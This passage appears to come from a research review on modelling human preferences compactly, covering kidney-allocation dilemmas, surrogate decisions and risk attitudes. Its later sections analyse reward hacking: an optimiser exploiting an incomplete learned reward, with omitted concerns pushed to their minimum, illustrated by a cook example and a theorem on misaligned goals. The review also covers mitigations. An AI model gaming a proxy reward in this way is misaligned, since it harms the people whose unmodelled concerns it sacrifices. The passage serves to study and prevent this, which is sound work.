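Here w_g is the group's average weights, and Σ_g records how much each weight varies between people and which weights vary together. For example, people who give a high weight to infants may also give a high weight to pregnancy. If so, a person's answer about one helps to estimate their weight on the other.

For the main test, Kim and colleagues took 10,000 respondents who had each judged 13 dilemmas. They drew samples of 4 to 128 people, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the last five. The predictions improved as the sample grew, but those from a version that treated respondents as unrelated to one another did not. Eight two-way choices can produce only 256 patterns of answers, so they are far too few to determine 18 weights on their own. Most of the model's information about a respondent comes from the group, so this is a clear case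 where a person's values can be described compactly given a shared model.

It is less clear how many dimensions separate the respondents, because Kim and colleagues did not count the dimensions of Σ_g. The estimate they published is based on 13 answers from each of 99 Danes, which is not much data for a matrix with 171 distinct entries. The study also can't show whether people would answer the same way again, because it used only each person's first session. There is some indirect evidence that the weights capture how people decide, since 1,727 American respondents took longer over dilemmas in which the model gave the two options similar probabilities.

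Rules can enter such models as extra features. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) added moral principles to a utilitarian model, which adds up the value of the characters on each side. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) included a penalty for the side whose pedestrians were crossing illegally. In these models, a principle about breaking the law becomes one more weight, which enough pedestrians can outweigh. That may describe the average visitor well, but it assumes that nobody treats the principle as absolute.

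### Choosing who gets a kidney

The best evidence on repeated high-stakes choices comes from studies at Duke University and Carnegie Mellon University in which participants see two imaginary patients and decide who should receive the only available kidney. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024) had participants judge 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order.

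The first study described patients by four features: years of life gained, child dependents, past drinking and past crimes. The second used five: years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and obesity. Boerstler and colleagues analysed 19 participants in the first study and 52 in the second, leaving out people who answered fewer than 300 questions.

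When one patient was the obvious choice, participants gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. For the three controversial pairs in the second study, this fell to 86–88%. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer.

These figures let us estimate how much more often people agree with themselves than with others, a quantity that is missing for chatbot answers. The last two columns below are estimates from the published averages and standard deviations.

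| Years of life gained (patient A, patient B) | Share choosing A | Same person answers alike twice | Two different people answer alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 20 | 63% | 78% | 53% |
| 10, 20 | 53% | 79% | 50% |
| 5, 10 | 72% | 82% | 60% |

The variance across people in the probability of choosing A is half the difference between the last two columns, or 0.11 to 0.15. If everyone had a firm opinion, it would be 0.20 to 0.25. So more than half of the variation in answers to these three pairs reflects differences between people that last at least two weeks, and the rest comes from people changing their answers. Researchers chose these pairs because they divide people, so the proportion would be lower for ordinary pairs.

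Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on about 74%. The researchers were surprised that the gap was so small. The two figures are not comparable, however, because the models of different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, while those of the same person were trained on one session each and were therefore less precise. Even for simulated participants who never deviated from a fixed rule, models from two sessions agreed on only 88% of pairs. Models of different people trained on one session each would probably have agreed on fewer than 74%, so the true gap is probably wider.

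The fixed rule was lexical. In the first study, the simulated participants chose the patient with more dependents and broke ties by drinking, then crimes, then years of life. Each feature had three possible values, scored here as 0, 1 or 2, with 2 the most favourable. Weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1 reproduce the rule in all 6,561 comparisons, because the last three features together can contribute at most 2 × (9 + 3 + 1) = 26, which is less than the 27 from a one-point difference in dependents. A good fit by a weighted sum is therefore no evidence that participants weighed the features against each other.

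### How people say they decide

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about their reasoning as they compared patients. Ten applied a threshold to a feature or transformed it in some other way before weighing it. Some counted only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, because they thought losing a parent was as terrible for one child as for two. Others gave weight to time on the waiting list only after five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Some features mattered only in combination. For example, a participant cared about dependents only if they were young.

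A weighted sum can handle most of this with extra columns, such as one for "has any dependents" and another for "has young dependents". The model stays low-rank if many people use the same columns, but if each person has their own threshold, the number of columns grows with the number of people.

One participant described a rule that, unlike a strict lexical rule, can't become a weighted sum on any scale. They compared years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years. Xu would gain 20 years and has no dependents, Yara would gain 16 and has one, and Zoe would gain 12 and has two. Yara beats Xu and Zoe beats Yara on dependents, but Xu beats Zoe because their years differ by eight. No reward function can reproduce these choices, because Yara would need a higher score than Xu, Zoe a higher score than Yara, and Xu a higher score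 than Zoe.

Such rules may seldom affect predictions. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) compared several models on data from Boerstler and colleagues' two studies, fitting each participant separately. One model, which the paper proposes, first transforms each feature, for instance by applying a threshold, and lets one feature change the effect of the others.

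| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated rule-followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Transformed features | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The transformed features improved accuracy by four percentage points for simulated participants, who followed rules like those from the interviews, but made almost no difference for real participants. One reason may be that thresholds and weights usually lead to the same choice. If someone considers only whether a patient has dependents, a model that weights the number of dependents will wrongly distinguish between one and two, but correctly distinguish between none and any. The error affects the predicted choice only when the other features are nearly balanced. Neither model allows cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, so comparing the models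 can't show how often people's choices are cyclic.

An accuracy of 90% is also not far from the most that any model could achieve. If people give their usual answer 93% of the time, which was the average over the six repeated pairs in the second study, a model that knew everybody's usual answer would be right 93% of the time. (The six pairs are not a random sample, so this is only a rough guide to the limit.)

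Many of the interviewees thought that assigning weights to features best described their process, although they could not say what the weights were. Weights may therefore be a fair summary of what they were trying to do. But nearly all of them also said, without prompting, that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should not count. This prohibition resembles a protected value, and the fitted models do not capture it because the experiments leave these features out. A developer who later added patients' race to the data would have to learn about the prohibition from another source.

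### Changes of mind

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, described patients by eight features and again repeated six pairs. The analysis covered 404 of the 1,410 participants, those who had completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. People who stay that long may be more careful than most. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when some features favoured one patient and some the other.

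Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured how many features a person relied on by taking the entropy of the features' importance, the same formula that underlies effective rank. People who spread importance over more features gave less stable answers. The most consistent participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired and taken shortcuts, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. The researchers point out that an assistant should ignore the change if it came from fatigue and follow it if the person had worked out what mattered, but that choices alone don't show which happened.

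They also fitted a model to each person and found that its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. That group's errors usually increased as more questions separated the prediction from the training data. A single language model trained on everybody's answers made more errors in every group than the personal models did, but it was a different type of model, so personalisation may not be the only reason. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) compared models of individuals and groups on two sets of kidney choices and also found that the individual models predicted better.

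Together, the kidney studies provide good evidence that four or five listed features predict most of a person's choices, and that many people have lasting preferences of their own. They provide almost no evidence about the number of dimensions, because none reports how many independent patterns there are in participants' weights, and their design meant that a weighted sum could not have revealed more than eight.

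### Treatment for patients who cannot choose

When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, doctors in most American states turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who should choose what the patient would have chosen. Researchers test surrogates by asking patients about imaginary situations, such as being in a coma after a stroke, and asking the surrogates to predict their answers. A 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues covered 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and found surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had picked were no more accurate than those assigned by law.

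Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, then asked whether a simple rule could predict patients' choices as well as surrogates do. Their rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where the rule applied, it was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the surrogates. Surrogates did better here than in the full review, probably because these scenarios were easier. Many scenarios gave no probabilities, so the researchers based the rule's prediction on whether the description sounded hopeful.

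The rule uses one feature of the situation and nothing about the patient, so its accuracy comes entirely from what most people share. Surrogates' predictions can be accurate for the same reason. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered treatments for a stroke. Surrogates correctly predicted whether the patient would choose a clot-dissolving drug over no treatment in 96% of cases. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have been more accurate. For a procedure to remove the clot, surrogates were right 87% of the time, compared with 90.5% for predicting "no" for everyone.

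Relatives' knowledge of what sets a patient apart adds surprisingly little when they predict the patient's treatment choices. Talking about treatment beforehand doesn't reliably help. The 2006 review found no benefit, and *I Wish I Knew* draws a similar conclusion from later research, although *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed preferences with the patient were considerably more accurate. Surrogates' own attitudes may also influence their answers. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that some errors reflect differences in willingness to take risks rather than a misunderstanding of what the partner wants.

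None of this shows that patients are alike. The simple rule is wrong for more than a fifth of answers, and some of those presumably come from people with firm views that differ from the majority's. Others come from people who will change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which end-of-life preferences were stable for most patients but changed unpredictably for about 30%. Without repeated answers from the same patients to the same scenarios, we can't tell how much of the rule's error a better predictor could remove.

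Researchers have proposed two ways to predict a patient's choices. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts, Annette Rid and David Wendler suggested in 2014 that a statistical model could do so from traits such as age, education and religion. Like collaborative filtering, the model would rely on similar people, but it would find them by their traits rather than their past ratings. Critics objected that such a prediction would ignore the patient's own reasons. A second group therefore proposed a personalised predictor, the P4, which would be a language model trained on material from the individual patient.

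*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* replies that imitating how someone writes is a different task from predicting which treatment they would choose. It accepts that the predictions could be accurate if the patient's writings contain relevant statements, for example about risk or religion. A similar problem arises when K is learned from choices in which no life is at stake. Years of emails about work and holidays may reveal a lot about a patient's tone and interests but nothing about whether they would want a ventilator.

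The dispute remains theoretical. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends the P4 against its critics at length but still describes the system as something that does not yet exist. No published test, including from 2025 or 2026, seems to have compared such a predictor with patients' actual choices. A useful test would also include the simple rule, since a P4 that was as accurate as surrogates might only be predicting the majority's answer.

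### Risk and money

Economists and psychologists have more often counted the dimensions directly. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits*, gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking. They found a general factor, meaning that people who reported taking more risks in one area tended to do so in others. They also found factors specific to particular areas, such as finance. The general factor was related to real activities such as smoking and was highly stable among 109 participants who repeated the measures six months later.

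But the factor came mainly from what people said about themselves, which was only weakly related to how they behaved in experimental games with real payments. A questionnaire and a gamble that both supposedly measure willingness to take risks can therefore give different results for the same person. An assistant that learned someone's attitude to risk from a questionnaire might be wrong about which investments they would choose.

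In *Econographics*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues measured 21 kinds of economic behaviour, including attitudes to risk and to other people's welfare, in a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Principal component analysis reduced these to six components, which is a simplification, though a smaller one than the single trait that some economic theories would suggest. As with questionnaires about values, the number of components depends on which measures the researchers chose. Both studies provide evidence about how many dimensions people differ along. They provide much less evidence about whether a few features of an option predict a particular choice, because each measure already summarises one or more answers.

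### Comparing high-stakes choices with tastes

No published study seems to have tested whether high-stakes choices are less compact than tastes by studying both in the same people with the same method, and the existing results are hard to compare. Personal weights predicted kidney choices well, whereas Eldagla and colleagues found that such weights added nothing to predictions about chatbot answers. This difference may come from the study designs rather than from people differing more about grave matters than about prose. The kidney researchers gave their models exactly the features that participants saw, while a model of chatbot answers has to extract the relevant features from text. Each kidney participant also answered hundreds of questions about the same few features.

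A fair comparison of high-stakes and low-stakes choices would use the same design for both. Each participant might choose between pairs of holiday flats and between pairs of kidney patients, with five features for each, the same number of questions and the same questions again two weeks later. Researchers could then compare how well weights predict each kind of choice, how many dimensions the weights have and how often people give the same answer both times. They would also need to let participants suggest other features, because with only five features the weights could have at most five dimensions for either kind of choice.

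Even then, the kidney choices would be hypothetical, as they were in the studies above. The Moral Machine's crashes were also hypothetical, and surrogates and patients answered questions about situations they were not in. Someone who calmly prefers the patient with more years to live might refuse to choose if both patients were in the room.

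## What is lost when a compact model is optimised

Most of the evidence so far concerns how well a model predicts people's choices between options presented by a researcher or website. An assistant also acts on its predictions when it writes an answer or makes a plan, often by searching many possibilities for the one with the highest predicted reward. A model that predicts most choices correctly can still be unsafe to use this way, because the search may lead to options unlike any that people have rated.

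### A cook who ignores health

Suppose the value of a dish is its flavour plus its effect on health, both measured in points, with the average restaurant dish scoring zero on each. Across restaurant menus, flavour and health are independent. Flavour has a variance of 19, while health has a variance of only 1 because restaurants that make their customers ill soon close.

A model that drops health still explains 95% of the variance in value, and its predictions correlate with the true values at √0.95, or about 0.975. If both features follow bell curves, the model picks the better of two random dishes 93% of the time. Even fairly strong optimisation does little harm as long as the dishes come from these menus. On average, the tastiest of 1,000 dishes has a value of 14.1, compared with 14.5 for the most valuable dish.

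Now give the cook a flavour enhancer. A dose of t grams adds t points of flavour and removes t²/10 points of health, so an average dish with t grams is worth

t − t²/10

The dish's true value is highest at 5 grams, where it is 2.5. But the model's score depends only on flavour, which rises with every gram, so a cook who maximises the score will use the largest possible dose. If that is 30 grams, the model predicts a value of 30, while the true value is 30 − 90 = −60, more than 13 standard deviations below the average restaurant dish.

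The 95% figure was correct for the menus. A feature's contribution to the variance is its squared weight times its own variance. A point of health always mattered as much as a point of flavour, but health contributed little because it varied little across the menus. Restaurants had already removed the dishes that would have shown its importance.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study this problem in general in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure regret, which is how far the resulting behaviour falls short of the best available. A sufficiently low test error guarantees low regret, but how low the error must be depends on the data. Test error is an average, so if a reward model is wrong by 1,000 points about an option that makes up one in a million of the data, the average rises by only 0.001, yet an optimiser may choose that option. Training a language model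 on an estimated reward makes this more likely, because it can shift the model towards answers that were rare or absent in the preference data (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when pursuing an incomplete goal is bound to make things worse. In their model, the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. A robot's goal is to increase a score that depends on only J of these attributes, where J is less than L, and rises with each of those J. The robot changes the world until the score reaches its maximum, or keeps raising it without limit. Resources are scarce, so beyond some point increasing one attribute reduces another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

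Their first theorem says that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the goal. The goal's value would then increase, so the state would not be final. The argument requires only that the robot be indifferent to whatever the goal leaves out, not hostile to it.

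The loss of the omitted attributes might still be worth it. A second theorem gives conditions under which the person must eventually end up below any level of utility u, whichever attributes the goal omits and however the robot optimises:

- For every u, the states that are both possible and worth at least u form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or bad.
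- The floor of at least one omitted attribute is low enough.

Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the set to be compact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of resources:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

where U is utility, C is the use of resources and sᵢ is the amount of the attribute. The set is compact if U and C are both sums of separate terms, every sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, and an extra unit of an attribute always costs at least some fixed amount.

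The cook's dishes also meet the compactness condition, if flavour cannot fall below zero, and they show how much depends on the floor. Suppose the only limit on the dose is that health cannot drop below a certain level:

| Floor on health | Dose the cook uses | True value of the dish |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 7.1 g | 2.1 |
| −10 | 10 g | 0 |
| −90 | 30 g | −60 |
| −1,000 | 100 g | −900 |

With a floor of −5, the cook who ignores health still improves the dish. The same is true with any floor if the trade-off never worsens. If every gram lowered health by half a point, however large the dose, each gram would add half a point of value overall, and leaving health out of the goal would do no harm. The theorem therefore supports the argument that value is fragile, but only where sacrifices become steadily less worthwhile and can grow very large.

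In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own illustration, utility stays fairly high. A recommender system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If the levels start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, utility starts at 16. When the system's goal includes only revenue and engagement, utility can rise to 20 during optimisation, with all four at 5, but it ends at 14.1, with diversity and well-being at zero. It falls no further because a negative level counts as much towards the limit of 100 as a positive one, so pushing diversity below zero wouldn't allow more revenue or engagement.

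The paper also describes ways to avoid the loss. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level, any rise in a suitably chosen goal also raises utility, but it is hard to hold constant a long list of attributes that nobody has written down. The person can instead revise the goal as the world changes. This works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the revisions. It doesn't work if the robot destroys a great deal of something for a tiny gain, and the only safe response then is to switch the robot off at once. When revision works, the goal should contain whichever attributes currently have the highest sensitivity. For the recommender, these are initially revenue and engagement. When all four levels reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and the person should stop the system, which in this case leaves utility at its maximum of 20.

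### Whether a low-rank reward omits anything

Each basis function in a five-function reward model can respond to hundreds of attributes, and the shared direction can penalise poison for everybody. Having fewer weights than people have concerns is therefore not enough for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem to apply. The risk is to people like Eve, whose allergy to rice no weight could express. The model gives her roughly the average reward for that attribute. If hardly anyone else cares about it, the average is close to zero, and the effect for her is much the same as leaving the attribute out.

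Concerns that few people share are also the first to go when an analyst limits the rank. Suppose an assistant recommends recipes, and every user's rating of a recipe goes up or down by one point depending on whether they like its style. In addition, 1% of users have a nut allergy that lowers their rating by ten points for the 5% of recipes that contain nuts. Style contributes a variance of 1 to the ratings. After subtraction of the mean row, the allergy contributes

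0.01 × 0.99 × 10² × 0.05 ≈ 0.05

An analyst who keeps only the strongest dimension will keep style. The allergy lowers a rating by ten points and would have to lower it by about 45 to contribute as much as style. Omitting the allergy would barely change average accuracy, because it affects fewer than one comparison in 1,000. The model captures the majority's tastes first, much as recommenders with few dimensions favour popular items. A value that a small group refuses to trade off is therefore at the same disadvantage as the allergy.

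A model can also miss a dimension because the original options gave people no reason to differ on it. The four diners' weights for heat (2, 1, −1 and −2) reproduced all their ratings. Suppose the restaurant now adds a pork dish. Ann and Dan rate it 10, while Ben and Cleo refuse it for religious reasons and rate it 0. These ratings are uncorrelated with the weights for heat, so the best linear prediction from those weights is 5 for everyone, which is five points off for each diner. More ratings of curry would not change that prediction. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of existing personalised reward models, which it says reduce preferences that vary with the situation to a small, fixed set of principles.

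### Concepts that the embeddings merge

A model can't distinguish between things that its embeddings represent in the same way, however many basis functions it has. In Eldagla and colleagues' library of 11 concepts, the directions for "safety" and "values" were about 11 degrees apart (cosine 0.98), and the five concepts related to quality had a combined effective rank of 1.54.

It is possible to estimate how much this hinders a fitted reward. Let s and v be the directions for safety and values, each of length one. A reward direction w gives a point of safety the reward w · s and a point of values the reward w · v. A w of length one can reward both almost fully. But to give safety a reward of 1 and values a reward of 0, w must have a length of at least

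1 / √(1 − 0.98²) ≈ 5

Fitting methods usually penalise the squared length, so the penalty for separating the two concepts is about 25 times as large. Unless the data contain many comparisons in which one answer is better on safety and the other is better on values, the fitted model will barely distinguish the two concepts. An assistant tuned for someone who cares about safety could then raise its score by changing the values its answers express, without making the answers any safer.

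The library may be partly responsible for the overlap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the pairs of answers that define its concepts, and it may have used similar contrasts for safety and for values. When Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write pairs for the same six concepts from identical prompts, the average cosine between the two versions of a concept was 0.67. For "repetition", it was −0.25. The choice of concepts also affects the effective rank, which rose from 3.48 to 5.19 in a revised library of 12 concepts, with six new stylistic ones and fewer about quality. The result is a clear warning about this one reward model, but it does not establish how many human concerns embeddings in general can separate.

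### Experiments with personalised rewards

Researchers have known for some years that optimising too hard against an ordinary reward model backfires. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the standard demonstration, by Gao and colleagues in 2023. As they trained a language model harder against one reward model, that model's scores diverged from those a separate reference reward model gave the same answers.

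In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) use personal rewards to steer a language model as it writes. At each step, the system considers the most likely next words and picks the one with the highest sum of log-probability and weighted reward. They then check how often this combined score ranks the user's preferred answer above the rejected one. The table gives their results for summaries of Reddit posts, with a language model of 1.7 billion parameters.

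| Method | Reward alone ranks correctly | Combined score ranks correctly |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| A small network for each user | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| One common reward | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| Language model without a reward | | 64.6% |

Every method in the table except LoRe did worse than the language model without guidance, though PReF's figure varied by about 12 points between runs. Across all methods and model sizes, the rank correlation between the two kinds of accuracy was only 0.08 to 0.31. LoRe's result shows that a reward with a few weights per user can guide a language model well, so low rank is not what made the other methods fail. On PRISM, a single reward shared by all users ranked answers correctly 77.9% of the time, more often than any personalised method. This fits Eldagla and colleagues' finding that personal weights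 added nothing on that dataset.

Rezk and colleagues also tested what the steered models write. They had the models write titles for researchers' abstracts and measured how many words these shared with the researchers' own titles. Methods whose reward accuracy differed by 20 points produced titles of almost the same quality, which shows that accuracy on finished answers is a poor guide to how a reward will work in use. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had already found this for reward models without personalisation. With a language model of 7 billion parameters, including examples of the user's past preferences in the prompt beat the best reward method by about three points. A history of choices may preserve details that a few weights lose. But steering also requires a reward model to score half-written text, so the gap is not good evidence that the personal weights omitted something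 important.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of ranking. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with a list of what the user who asked it wanted from an answer. A language model wrote one answer that followed the list and another that avoided it, and human annotators rated both kinds as generally good. The most accurate reward model, which had no information about the user, ranked the answer that followed the list higher 72–76% of the time, depending on the subject.

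Ma and colleagues then optimised against six general reward models in two ways. In one, a small language model wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model picked the best. In the other, they trained the language model on the reward. A larger language model judged the results against each user's list. The six models' ranking on the benchmark correlated with their ranking in these tests at 0.26 for picking and 0.37 for training. Two earlier personalised benchmarks had lower correlations, from 0.03 to 0.14. The researchers call their benchmark a faithful predictor, but with only six models a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

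None of these experiments closely resembles the cook's situation. Picking among 16 answers is weak optimisation. If one answer in a million exploited something that the reward model does not measure, a set of 16 would include such an answer about once in 60,000 attempts. Training can shift a model further, but a judge who checks only the listed criteria will not notice damage to anything else. To test for such damage directly, researchers would leave a feature that they know matters to users out of the reward model, optimise with increasing strength, and measure what happens to that feature. No published study seems to have done this with a personalised reward model.

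### Uncertain weights and missing features

One remedy is to make the assistant cautious about what it has not learned. Suppose the cook's model includes health, but the user has only ever compared dishes that were equally healthy. The estimated weight on health might be zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The predicted reward for a dish with t grams of enhancer then has a standard deviation of t²/10. A cook who subtracts one standard deviation from each predicted reward will maximise t − t²/10 and stop at 5 grams, which happens to be the best dose. If the model has no basis function for health, this standard deviation is zero and the cook uses all 30 grams.

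Lee and colleagues' model likewise includes uncertainty only about the weights on functions it already has. They mainly measure its accuracy on pairs of answers, not the results of optimisation.

A related remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that the loss from optimising an imperfect reward depends on the difference between that reward and the person's true reward, and uses this to explain why combining several models helps. Averaging reduces errors that vary from model to model, but not errors that all the models share. For example, models trained on the same restaurant menus would all omit the enhancer's effect on health.

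Asking the person directly can do more. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers someone who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee and is careful about a laptop but pays little attention to how close the cup comes to people. The system works out from the demonstrations which features the person taught well. It keeps the weights for those features, discards its estimates for the poorly taught ones, and assumes that features irrelevant to the task have weights near zero. It then shows the person two movements that differ in a poorly taught feature, with an explanation of which feature to concentrate on. In simulations with few questions, starting from the corrected weights beat the standard method by up to 30.8%. In a user study, the corrected weights and the explanations each improved the learned reward.

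This would probably have protected the cook's customers if health had been on the list of features. The method needs that list in advance and relies on a language model to judge which features are irrelevant. If the language model wrongly marks a feature as irrelevant, that feature's weight starts near zero and the robot is unlikely to ask about it.

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) address features that nobody has listed. They observe that any finite set of features excludes some possible rewards, however flexibly a model combines them. When their robot detects that its features are incomplete, it asks the person to teach the missing one, for example by repeatedly guiding its arm from above a laptop to a safe distance. The robot then adds the feature to its set and updates the reward. This depends on the person being there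 to correct the robot in a situation where the feature matters, and someone who has only seen ordinary dishes has had no reason to mention poison.

### Limiting the search

Developers can also accept that the reward is incomplete and optimise it less. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) replaces the highest-scoring answer with a random choice among ordinary answers whose score exceeds a threshold. It proves that performance under this rule does not decline as the number of candidate answers grows.

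To see why this works, suppose in the cook's example that one restaurant dish in a million contains the full 30 grams of enhancer. Three million dishes have a 95% chance of including at least one of these, and a cook choosing the tastiest would pick it, for a value of about −60. A cook choosing at random from the tastiest 1% would pick one only once in 10,000 times. The average value would be about 11.6, not much below the 14.1 from choosing the tastiest of 1,000. This method is safe only if ordinary dishes are mostly safe, and the cook cannot produce anything better than what restaurants already serve.

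Other methods keep a system close to its reward model's training data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes one, BSPO, that discourages a language model from writing answers unlike those in that data. Such limits suit an assistant that adjusts the tone or length of its answers, but they are harder to accept for one that plans a business or designs a medicine, because its purpose is to find options nobody has considered.

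Staying close to familiar options also doesn't protect the user with a nut allergy, since recipes with nuts are ordinary. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that personalised rewards may be especially easy to exploit because they are learned from little and often narrow feedback, and suggests combining them with a shared safety model that filters out harmful answers. A shared filter would block poison, but it would not block nuts unless it had information about the allergy. The user would have to tell the assistant about the allergy, and the assistant would have to exclude every recipe with nuts before comparing the rest, instead of treating the statement as more evidence about the user's weights.
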